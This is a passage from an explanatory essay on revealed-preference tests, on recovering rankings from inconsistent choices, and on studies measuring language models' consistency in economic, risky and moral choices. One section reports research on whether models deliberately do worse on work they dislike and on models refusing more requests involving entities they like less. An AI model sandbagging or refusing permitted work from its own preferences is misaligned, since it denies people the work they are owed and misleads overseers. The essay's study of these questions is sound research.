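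e^(uA/τ) / (e^(uA/τ) + e^(uB/τ))

where uA and uB are the logits and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls the randomness. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, the model picks A 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks A.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the stable part of utility. Choices sampled at a high temperature can therefore contain violations even when the logits rank the options consistently. Their argument covers single-token answers. A model that writes out its reasoning first makes many random draws, and an early one can change the final answer.

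### GPT-3.5 divides a hundred points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran an early GARP test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two commodities at randomly chosen prices. Each record contained 25 such choices, and they collected 100 records in each of four domains:

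- risk: two assets, only one of which would pay out
- time: money today and money in a month
- social: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger
- food: meat and tomatoes

They also gave the tasks to 347 people and tried two other formats with the model. One gave the same prices as points per unit instead of the original units per point, and the other offered 11 combinations from each budget instead of a free choice.

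| Domain | GPT records with no violations | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people | GPT, prices as points per unit | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| **Time** | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| **Social** | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| **Food** | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test could detect random behaviour, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The model became less consistent when the format varied. People also became less consistent in some domains, but by a smaller amount than the model.

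The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices may explain how GPT-3.5 scored so well. The functions were almost the same in all four domains. Each gave the two commodities nearly equal weight, even when one was money for the model and the other was money for a stranger, and each had a curvature parameter close to one half. If the weights were exactly equal and the parameter exactly one half, the best choice would be to divide the points in proportion to the two exchange rates. For example, if a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, two-thirds of the points would go on A.

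That rule satisfies GARP whatever A and B are. A model could follow it by copying a ratio from the prompt, so high scores need not reflect any preference for meat or money. When prices are given as points per unit, the ratio in the prompt is inverted, and GPT-3.5 responded poorly to prices in that format. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.95 or stronger in every domain under the original format, but ranged from −0.50 to 0.27 under this one. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

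They also asked the model to answer as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate, among other roles, and its scores hardly changed. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports a much larger effect for professional roles. In a similar two-good test, OpenAI's o1-mini had an average CCEI of 0.916 with no special role, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert.

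Wen concludes that specialised roles increase GARP violations, but the counts don't clearly show this: there were 99 with no special role, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert. A CCEI of 0.127 is also surprisingly low. With a fixed budget of 100 points, two purchases can contradict each other that badly only if one good's price rises about eightfold, the other's falls to about an eighth, and the model spends nearly everything on the more expensive good each time. Wen also gives GPT's CCEI in the earlier study as 0.873, although Chen and colleagues report at least 0.997 for the original format. Wen's experiment is weak evidence about professional roles until someone repeats it.

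### Gambles and arithmetic

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and *continuity*. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Models of various families and sizes complied more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering, as many newer models can. Unless told otherwise, the reasoning models usually chose the option with the highest expected value (average payoff).

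A prompt could still change what the models chose. When Tak and colleagues primed a small model, Qwen3-4B, with fear, it almost never gambled, even at favourable odds. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so it still behaved like a fairly coherent agent, but one with different preferences.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on menus of assets, each described by its expected return and how much that return varied. The models ranked assets transitively or nearly so, and reliably rejected assets that were worse on both measures. All were risk averse, though to different degrees. However, moving an asset to a different place on the menu could change how highly a model valued it. Adding a clearly inferior third asset could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

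These shifts change a model's preferred option only when it is close to indifferent. If being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's logit, the order matters only when the two logits would otherwise differ by less than 0.5. A test that includes only choices where the model strongly prefers one option would therefore miss the inconsistency, just as a test using budgets that never cross can't show that a shopper is inconsistent.

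*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details affect different generations of models. The test uses gambles and does not check GARP. In the basic version, a model chooses between a 50 per cent chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount of between 5 and 15. The model's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount it treats as equal in value to the gamble. The researchers repeated each question 50 times and varied the order of the options, the answer format and the wording.

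Among fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, newer and larger ones generally gave more stable answers. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a value the researchers count as risk neutral. Most of the variations made almost no difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so the higher numbers for Opus 5 mean less stability.)

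Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they more often calculate expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol treated most scenarios as arithmetic problems and gave little weight to the stakes or to any legal constraints. A model that does this will be very consistent, but its choices reflect little beyond the numbers in the prompt.

### Choices that arithmetic can't settle

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 510. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the 2025 study reported that the models' preferences were transitive and fitted a utility function, and that larger models were more coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies the same kind of test to seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per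 cent of the others, and the preferences passed checks for transitivity.

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that fitting a fixed set of choices is enough. Suppose a model prefers rehousing 50 stray dogs to building a new library, and prefers rehousing 80 dogs to rehousing 50. It should then prefer rehousing 80 dogs to building the library. If it chooses the library instead, its preferences form a circular triad.

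To test this, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
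| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| **Nemotron 3 Super** | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| **GLM-4.5** | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the one intended to be better 97 per cent of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with size, because the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. They also find that reasoning improves coherence more than size does. That was clearly true of the three GPT-5.4 models, but reasoning made little difference to two of the others and lowered GLM-4.5's score.

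The pass rate also depends on how decisive a model is. A model that always chooses the library passes because its win rates never fall, even though the number of dogs has no effect on its choices. A model with seven different win rates in random order would pass about once in 5,040 tries. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a clear upward trend in only 58 per cent of comparisons with reasoning on, the lowest figure for any model. Some of its high score may therefore come from answers that did not change with the version.

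Other studies have found inconsistencies that are hard to explain by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a cycle in the choices of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, about whom to sacrifice in an accident. The model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The paper attributes such patterns to a single model using several rankings.

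Numerical judgements can also conflict. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a rug, it should also estimate that the person would pay £10 to swap the rug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models on such relationships in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

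### Do the answers predict conduct?

A consistent set of answers would matter more if it predicted what a model does in other situations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this with five leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured each model's preferences between entities in two ways, and the results were highly consistent. They then gave the models other work without telling them to act on those preferences.

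Slama and colleagues found that all five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences and refused requests more often when the requests involved entities they liked less. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved an entity they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model was less accurate on such questions, and two showed no significant difference. On longer tasks that required a series of actions, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

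The researchers wanted to know whether a model might deliberately do worse on work it disliked. They found little sign of this, but they did not test for it directly. Giving advice is also much closer to stating a preference than answering a factual question is. Likewise, people's consistency scores carried over between similar laboratory tasks but not to supermarket shopping.

Models' answers to direct questions also differ from how they play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used those answers to predict models' moves in the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

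### Training with violations

Researchers can also use violations to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, and Andrews proposes 1 − CCEI as one such penalty. The model would divide budgets at many prices, and software would score its answers without a human judging which were right. Kader's three purchases, with a CCEI of 7/9, would receive a penalty of 2/9.

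The CCEI suits this purpose because it is continuous, but it can fail to detect a violation when there are exact ties. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range solves this problem if the model always spends its whole budget and its choices depend only on the current prices and income. Exact ties then have zero probability, so the penalty is zero only when the record satisfies GARP.

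The penalty can't make a model's aims good. A model that always splits its budget equally between two goods has a penalty of zero, whatever the user needs. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals, so other training would still be essential. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports, for example, that models with coherent preferences valued people differently according to their religion and nationality.

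The penalty may also do nothing about less serious violations until the model has fixed the worst one, because the CCEI usually depends on a single comparison.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object that the penalty might disrupt training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They cite the finding by Nitsch and colleagues that people's scores change with how an experiment presents the choices. This matters less in training than in ranking people, because a trainer can vary the presentation and penalise inconsistency across all the versions.

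Aguiar and Kashaev instead use GARP to create training examples. Their model, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 consumers, each making 50 choices among three goods. For each choice, a program drew random bundles until it found one that kept the consumer's record consistent with GARP. They trained Chronos-2 further on these records, then tested it on the 154 people in the three-asset experiment described earlier. It predicted each person's remaining choices from their first 35.

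The extra training reduced the prediction error by 31 per cent for the next choice, and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Few of these people satisfied GARP, so training on perfectly consistent examples helped the model predict the choices of people who were only roughly consistent. But these figures are relative to the original model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the examples' consistency and how much came from seeing 50,000 consumers spend within a budget.

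## Recovering a ranking from inconsistent choices

When someone's choices form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, but an observer may still need one. A daughter ordering dinner for her father has to pick something even if his past orders conflict, so she has to decide which of them to discount. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this, each based on a different assumption about what caused the cycle.

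### The closest ranking

One approach is to find the ranking that best fits the choices, which two of the measures described earlier can do. The Houtman–Maks method takes the ranking from the largest consistent set of choices. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead use the ranking with the fewest total swaps, where the number of swaps for each choice is the number of available options ranked above the chosen one.

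These methods can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a woman orders a drink on five days:

| Available | Chosen |
|---|---|
| tea, coffee, juice, water | water |
| tea, coffee, juice, water | water |
| tea, water | tea |
| coffee, water | coffee |
| juice, water | juice |

A ranking with water last contradicts two of her choices, and a ranking with water first contradicts three. The Houtman–Maks method therefore puts water last. But if water is last, she passed over three better drinks on each of the first two days, which makes six swaps. Putting water first gives only three swaps, one for each of the other days, and putting it anywhere in between gives four or five. The swaps method therefore puts water first. Neither method determines the order of the other three drinks.

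The swaps method in effect keeps a tally for each pair of options. The woman chose water twice when tea was available, and tea once when water was available, so water leads that tally. Water also leads in its tallies against coffee and juice.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the method recovers the agent's true ranking if, for every pair of options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all menus containing both. Any other ranking has at least two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices in which both were available and the agent took one of them. Since the agent took the better one more often, the exchange lowers the total. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, which must therefore have the lowest total.

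The condition holds if the agent has a stable ranking but occasionally picks at random, or if independent errors disturb the agent's judgement of each option. Even then, the Houtman–Maks method can fail to recover the ranking because it treats all mistakes alike. If tea is the best option on a menu, for example, choosing coffee and choosing water count as equal mistakes, so neither choice helps to rank coffee against water.

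In practice the two methods often give similar rankings of who is more consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the juice and potato chips experiment, in which 58 of the 128 participants had violations, and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two measures among those 58. But the measures ranked some participants in opposite orders. One participant's choices could be made consistent by dropping two of the eleven or by making five swaps, while another's needed three drops or three swaps.

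The swaps method fails when people overlook good options. If a diner's favourite dish is on the second page of the menu and she never turns to that page, she will always choose something else, and the closest ranking will put her favourite near the bottom. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest giving some swaps more weight than others, but to choose the weights, the analyst would have to know which dishes she tends to miss. The method also can't choose a ranking for a single circular triad, because three rankings tie, each contradicting one choice.

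### Keeping only the safe comparisons

A more cautious observer can leave some options unranked. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available.

This rule can't produce a loop if the agent has faced every possible menu. Suppose the rule ranked tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa above tea. The agent must have chosen something from the menu of all three. If it chose coffee, it did so when tea was available, so the rule would not have ranked tea above coffee. The same reasoning applies to the other two drinks.

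Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as guidance in their own right, not as evidence of a hidden preference, and they accept that the guidance is ambiguous where choices conflict. Suppose a man picks a salad when he orders lunch a day ahead, but chips when he orders at lunchtime. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, and others the later one because he could then properly appreciate what he was getting. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone cannot settle this, so their rule leaves salad and chips unranked unless the analyst has grounds for excluding one of the choices.

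The rule ignores how often the agent made each choice, which can lead to odd results. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that, with numbers added, looks like this:

- tea over coffee, 49 times
- coffee over water, 49 times
- water over tea, once
- coffee from a menu of all three, once

The person never took tea when water was available, so the rule ranks water above tea, based on only two occasions. It leaves tea and coffee unranked because the person ordered coffee once, despite ordering tea 49 times. The swaps method ranks tea first, coffee second and water last, with a total of two swaps.

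In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) proposes a different test for choices between pairs. He assumes that the agent has a true ranking but sometimes chooses by mistake. His rule, the transitive core, keeps a preference for x over y only if every option that beats x also beats y, and x beats every option that y beats. Nishimura proved that this is the only rule that satisfies six reasonable conditions. One is that the rule never adds a preference that the choices don't show, and another is that it keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle.

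The core can discard many preferences. The woman in the earlier example chose between each pair of five drinks. Nine of her ten choices fitted the ranking tea, coffee, cocoa, juice, water, but she also chose water over tea. The core drops her preference for tea over coffee because water beats tea but doesn't beat coffee. It drops coffee over water because tea beats coffee but doesn't beat water. Only three of her ten preferences survive: coffee over cocoa, coffee over juice, and cocoa over juice. The closest ranking would reverse only her choice of water over tea. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would keep all ten preferences, including those that form cycles, because she never chose from a larger menu.

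With so many comparisons at risk, an observer might learn little from these rules. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested this on two datasets. In one, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments, facing every possible menu from two sets of four plans. The other covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The choices of 54 students and all the shoppers contained cycles. For these people, Bouacida and Martin calculated how many pairs of options each rule could rank and how many options it left as possible best choices on a typical menu.

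| | Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|
| **Students: pairs ranked** | 80% | 76% |
| **Students: possible best choices per menu** | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| **Shoppers: pairs ranked** | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| **Shoppers: possible best choices per menu** | 1.31 | 1.60 |

Both rules usually narrowed a menu to one or two options. The core produced no loops, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule produced them for 19 per cent of the shoppers, who had not faced every possible menu.

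The total number of cycles is a poor predictor of how precise these rules will be. Among the shoppers, it explained only 4 per cent of the variation in precision for Bernheim and Rangel's rule and 8 per cent for the core. The number of direct loops is a better predictor, because each loop prevents Bernheim and Rangel's rule from ranking exactly one pair. Together with a few related measures, such as how highly the unranked options stand, direct loops explained 65 per cent of the variation for that rule and 85 per cent for the core.

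Precise guidance can still be wrong. If flashy packaging misleads a shopper every time, her choices are consistent, and both rules will rank the flashy brand first.

### One utility plus noise

If someone makes the same choice many times, the observer can also use how often each option wins. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a utility and uses the earlier formula for a language model's choice between two answers, replacing logits with utilities and setting the temperature to 1. The *Boltzmann model* extends this to menus of any size. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αu), where u is its utility and α is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher α means less noise. Both models treat any departure from the ranking as noise, and these departures are more common when two options have similar utilities.

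These models are easiest to work with in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing a divided by the chance of choosing b. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b equal ua − ub, the difference between their utilities. Around a loop, these differences cancel:

(ua − ub) + (ub − uc) + (uc − ua) = 0

Real choices need not obey this. Suppose someone usually chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, with log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. These add up to 2.4, so no utilities can match all three. The least-squares method, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, spreads the excess evenly and treats 0.8 on each link as error:

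| Choice | Observed frequency | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Left for the utilities | Frequency the utilities predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 73% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| b over c | 73% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| c over a | 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 40% |

Utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and −0.2 for c fit what is left. The person chose c over a 60 per cent of the time, but the model ranks a above c because the preferences for a over b and for b over c are stronger than the preference for c over a. Analysts more often use maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the person faced each pair equally often, it gives utilities of about 0.18, 0 and −0.18, and so the same ranking.

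The utilities make the person look almost indifferent, but the choices show fairly strong preferences that form a cycle. The cyclic part accounts for eight-ninths of the sum of the squared log-odds. More data would make the cycle more certain, but the model still could not represent it.

### Keeping the cyclic part

Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons between possible answers, and usually summarise those comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to this model by giving each answer a position in an abstract space as well as a utility. The log-odds of someone choosing answer a over answer b are the difference in utility plus a term that depends on the two positions and changes sign when a and b are swapped.

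In the example above, we can place a, b and c evenly around a circle and give each an advantage of 0.8 over the next one clockwise. Adding utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 then reproduces the log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 exactly.

Huang and colleagues show that the utilities are still needed, because a model with only the cyclic term can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a loop. A complicated loop can fill the whole space, leaving no room for that answer. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well models judge answers, their combined model did better than either part alone, but the improvement was modest, at 1.23 per cent for one small model.

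Describing the cycle more accurately does not identify a best option. Huang and colleagues use game theory to train the chatbot towards a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat more than half the time. For a, b and c, the mixture is about 41 per cent a, 41 per cent c and 18 per cent b. A chatbot can vary its answers this way, but the daughter is ordering only one dinner for her father and still has to choose a dish.

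### Several rankings

A cycle can also come from someone who switches between several consistent rankings. In Dean's example, how someone ranks an umbrella and a bicycle depends on whether it is raining. If the observer doesn't know the weather, the choices look inconsistent. The method of Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, mentioned earlier as a measure of inconsistency, sorts the choices into as few consistent groups as possible and takes one ranking from each.

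The person in the earlier breakfast example had three equally common moods and chose muesli over oats, oats over cornflakes, and cornflakes over muesli two-thirds of the time each. The log-odds are 0.69 on every link of this cycle, so the pattern is entirely cyclic and a Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same utility, as if the person were indifferent. Yet they have a definite ranking in every mood, and someone who relied on the model might serve muesli when they were in the mood that ranks it last. Choices from the full menu would not reveal the error, since the person would take each option a third of the time, just as an indifferent person might.

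Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's model can explain any record of choices, because every choice may have its own ranking. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, points out that the model therefore has no empirical content. An analyst can object only that it needs an implausible number of rankings.

One safeguard is to test whether the extra rankings predict held-out choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, does this with seven language models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four questions: whom to sacrifice in an accident, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which city has more people. The researchers assumed that each answer came either from one of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings or, with some probability, from a coin flip. They fitted this mixture to four-fifths of the pairs.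 In most cases it predicted the rest at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on accidents and half-lives.

The next table gives the effective number of rankings for each model, in which a rarely used ranking counts as less than one. Asterisks mark estimates that are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge.

| Model | Accidents | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
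|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1 14B** | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| **Qwen 3.6 35B** | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

For moral questions, the researchers interpret the extra rankings as competing values. They applied the same method to people's answers about accidents and found that one ranking, which gave priority to protecting children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 per cent of the comparisons. Another, which gave priority to protecting doctors and executives, accounted for 26 per cent. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the more common one.

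But competing values can't explain why OLMo 3 7B has nearly five rankings of cities by population. The researchers attribute these to confusion about particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. If patchy knowledge can produce several rankings, finding several on a moral question does not prove that a model has several sets of values.

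The highest figures may also be unreliable, because the mixture allowed at most five rankings and the method was reliable only up to four in tests on simulated data. Several rankings also can't fully explain the cycles. The paper reports significant departures from a single noisy ranking for every model and question, including the three questions on which the mixture found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

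### Known biases

An observer who knows what kinds of mistakes people make can include those mistakes in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting* to the Boltzmann model. Hyperbolic discounting divides the utility of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

This can make people change their minds on the way to dinner. Suppose a woman values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut shop at 6, and k is 1. The donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. When she sets out, the café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the donut shop 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the shop is worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route that avoided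 the shop.

Her route suggests that she wanted to go to the café, even though she ended up eating donuts. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that makes such inferences. It calculates how likely many different combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise are to produce the observed route, and updates the probability of each combination. In one test, a simulated diner went to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café.

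That is not much better than even, though the program assigns a higher probability to the diner preferring the café when it assumes less noise. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people evidence that the diner liked the café, then asked them to explain similar routes. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This suggests that the program's inferences resemble people's, but people can misjudge each other's preferences too.

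The program can infer only the biases its designers included, so it may classify any other bias as a preference. It also treats the undiscounted utilities as what the diner really wants. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the café and the donut shop unranked, because the diner's choice depends on when she makes it.

### Choices that need an excuse

People sometimes choose an option because they would be embarrassed to refuse it. Ridout's model assumes that a person has one stable ranking and picks their favourite among the options they can justify. An option is justifiable if a good and reasonable person might rank it first.

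Ridout's main example comes from a 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two rooms in which films were playing. A person in a wheelchair was sitting in one of the rooms. Participants usually chose the empty room if the films were different, but not if they were the same. Ridout imagines someone who makes three choices in this setting:

- film 1 alone over film 2 alone
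- film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone
- film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger

These choices form a cycle. In Ridout's model, the person prefers film 1 to film 2 but cares most about avoiding the stranger. They can claim to be choosing the film when the films differ, but they have no such excuse when the films are the same, so they sit with the stranger.

In this model, an observer can recover the true ranking from the cycle and one more choice, made from a menu of all three options. Ridout proves that the option chosen from the full menu must be in the middle of the true ranking. The option that beats it in a pairwise choice is at the top, and the remaining one is at the bottom. If the person chooses film 2 alone from the full menu, the true ranking from best to worst is therefore film 1 alone, film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger.

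Other methods give the opposite result from the same four choices. The Houtman–Maks and swaps methods both discount the choice of film 1 alone over film 2 alone, so they rank film 2 alone first, film 1 with the stranger second, and film 1 alone, Ridout's top option, last. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also ranks film 1 with the stranger above film 1 alone, because the person never chose film 1 alone when film 1 with the stranger was available. That comparison is reliable only if the person's choices are not meant to hide anything.

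A model with several rankings could also misidentify the preference behind the choices. In a 2004 study that Ridout cites, Norton and colleagues asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. Participants tended to choose the man whether he had more education and the woman more experience, or the reverse. They explained their choices by whichever qualification the man had more of. A single preference for hiring men explains this pattern more simply than the two rankings an observer might infer, one for education and one for experience.

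Ridout's model, unlike one with unlimited rankings, can be inconsistent with observed choices. Suppose a man would buy either of two encyclopedias if a shop offered only that one, but buys neither when it offers both. No stable ranking combined with a need for justification can produce these choices, because he rejected leaving without a book when each encyclopedia was offered alone.

However, the model is hard to test on one person. Someone who has just claimed to prefer film 1 may feel unable to claim the opposite a minute later, so the observer needs choices the person made in isolation. Ridout suggests comparing choices made under different amounts of social pressure. If the model is right, people who choose in private should have more excuses available and make choices closer to their true ranking.

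## Why consistent choices do not by themselves reveal values

A preference ranking inferred from inconsistent choices depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's mistakes. The same is true of a ranking inferred from consistent choices, because someone who makes the same mistake every time is also consistent.

### What a violation or a pass implies

A GARP violation shows that at least one of the test's assumptions is false, but not which one. The agent may have chosen badly, or the observer may have missed a change of tastes or misdescribed the options.

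An agent may have a stable ranking even if it doesn't choose what it likes best, as in Ridout's example of the two films and the stranger. In a similar case from *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023), someone chooses a selfish option over a riskier donation, claiming to be cautious, and chooses it again over a safer donation, claiming to enjoy risk. When all three options are available, neither excuse works, so he donates, although his preferences have not changed.

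When a record of choices satisfies GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits it, but that function may not describe what the agent values. Suppose a shop sells juice in tall and squat cartons that each hold one litre. A man who wants as much juice as possible wrongly believes that the tall ones hold a litre and a half. Tall cartons are £1.40, squat ones are £1, and he has £14 to spend. He buys ten tall cartons and gets ten litres, when he could have bought fourteen squat ones and got fourteen. He will never violate GARP, however often he shops, because he always maximises the same function, which counts a tall carton as one and a half squat ones. An observer who mistook this function for his values would conclude that he likes tall cartons.

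An agent may also mislead the observer on purpose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses Afriat's theorem to test whether an enemy radar is maximising a utility function and, if so, to estimate that function. It also covers how to design a radar that hides its utility function from such a test.

### How any behaviour fits any goal

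The juice buyer's choices have at least two explanations, a false belief about cartons and a fondness for tall ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises for any behaviour. They divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour, but to make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

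Even then, behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, if only by ignoring it. More data can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the agent will do. Someone who wants to help the agent can't rule out a large loss either, because whatever they do, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

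Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything.** The juice buyer wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
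- **A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward.** The reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The juice buyer's only goal is to do exactly what he does.
- **An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.** The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The juice buyer hates doing what he does, and always does what he hates most.

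These explanations are short because each can be built from any other explanation of the behaviour. Running that explanation's planner on its reward function gives a program for what the agent does, and a few more lines turn that program into any of the three pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner pursues the reverse of the reward it is given, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. For example, the juice buyer might want as little juice as possible but always do what he believes will get him the most, and a helper who accepted this explanation would take his juice away.

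Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. These *normative assumptions* do not come from the behaviour. They also conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how much of each choice is error. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

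### Evidence from outside the record

In practice, an observer can also run experiments, such as telling the juice buyer that both cartons hold a litre. If he then switches to squat cartons, he was not buying tall ones for their own sake. Such experiments rule out many explanations of a short record of choices, but they don't rule out absurd ones, such as a fixed rule of buying tall cartons until someone tells him their size.

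If he said that he likes juice, that would be behaviour too, and a planner that reverses his goals in the shop could also reverse them in conversation. To believe him, we have to assume that people usually try to say what they want, which is reasonable but can't be inferred from his purchases.

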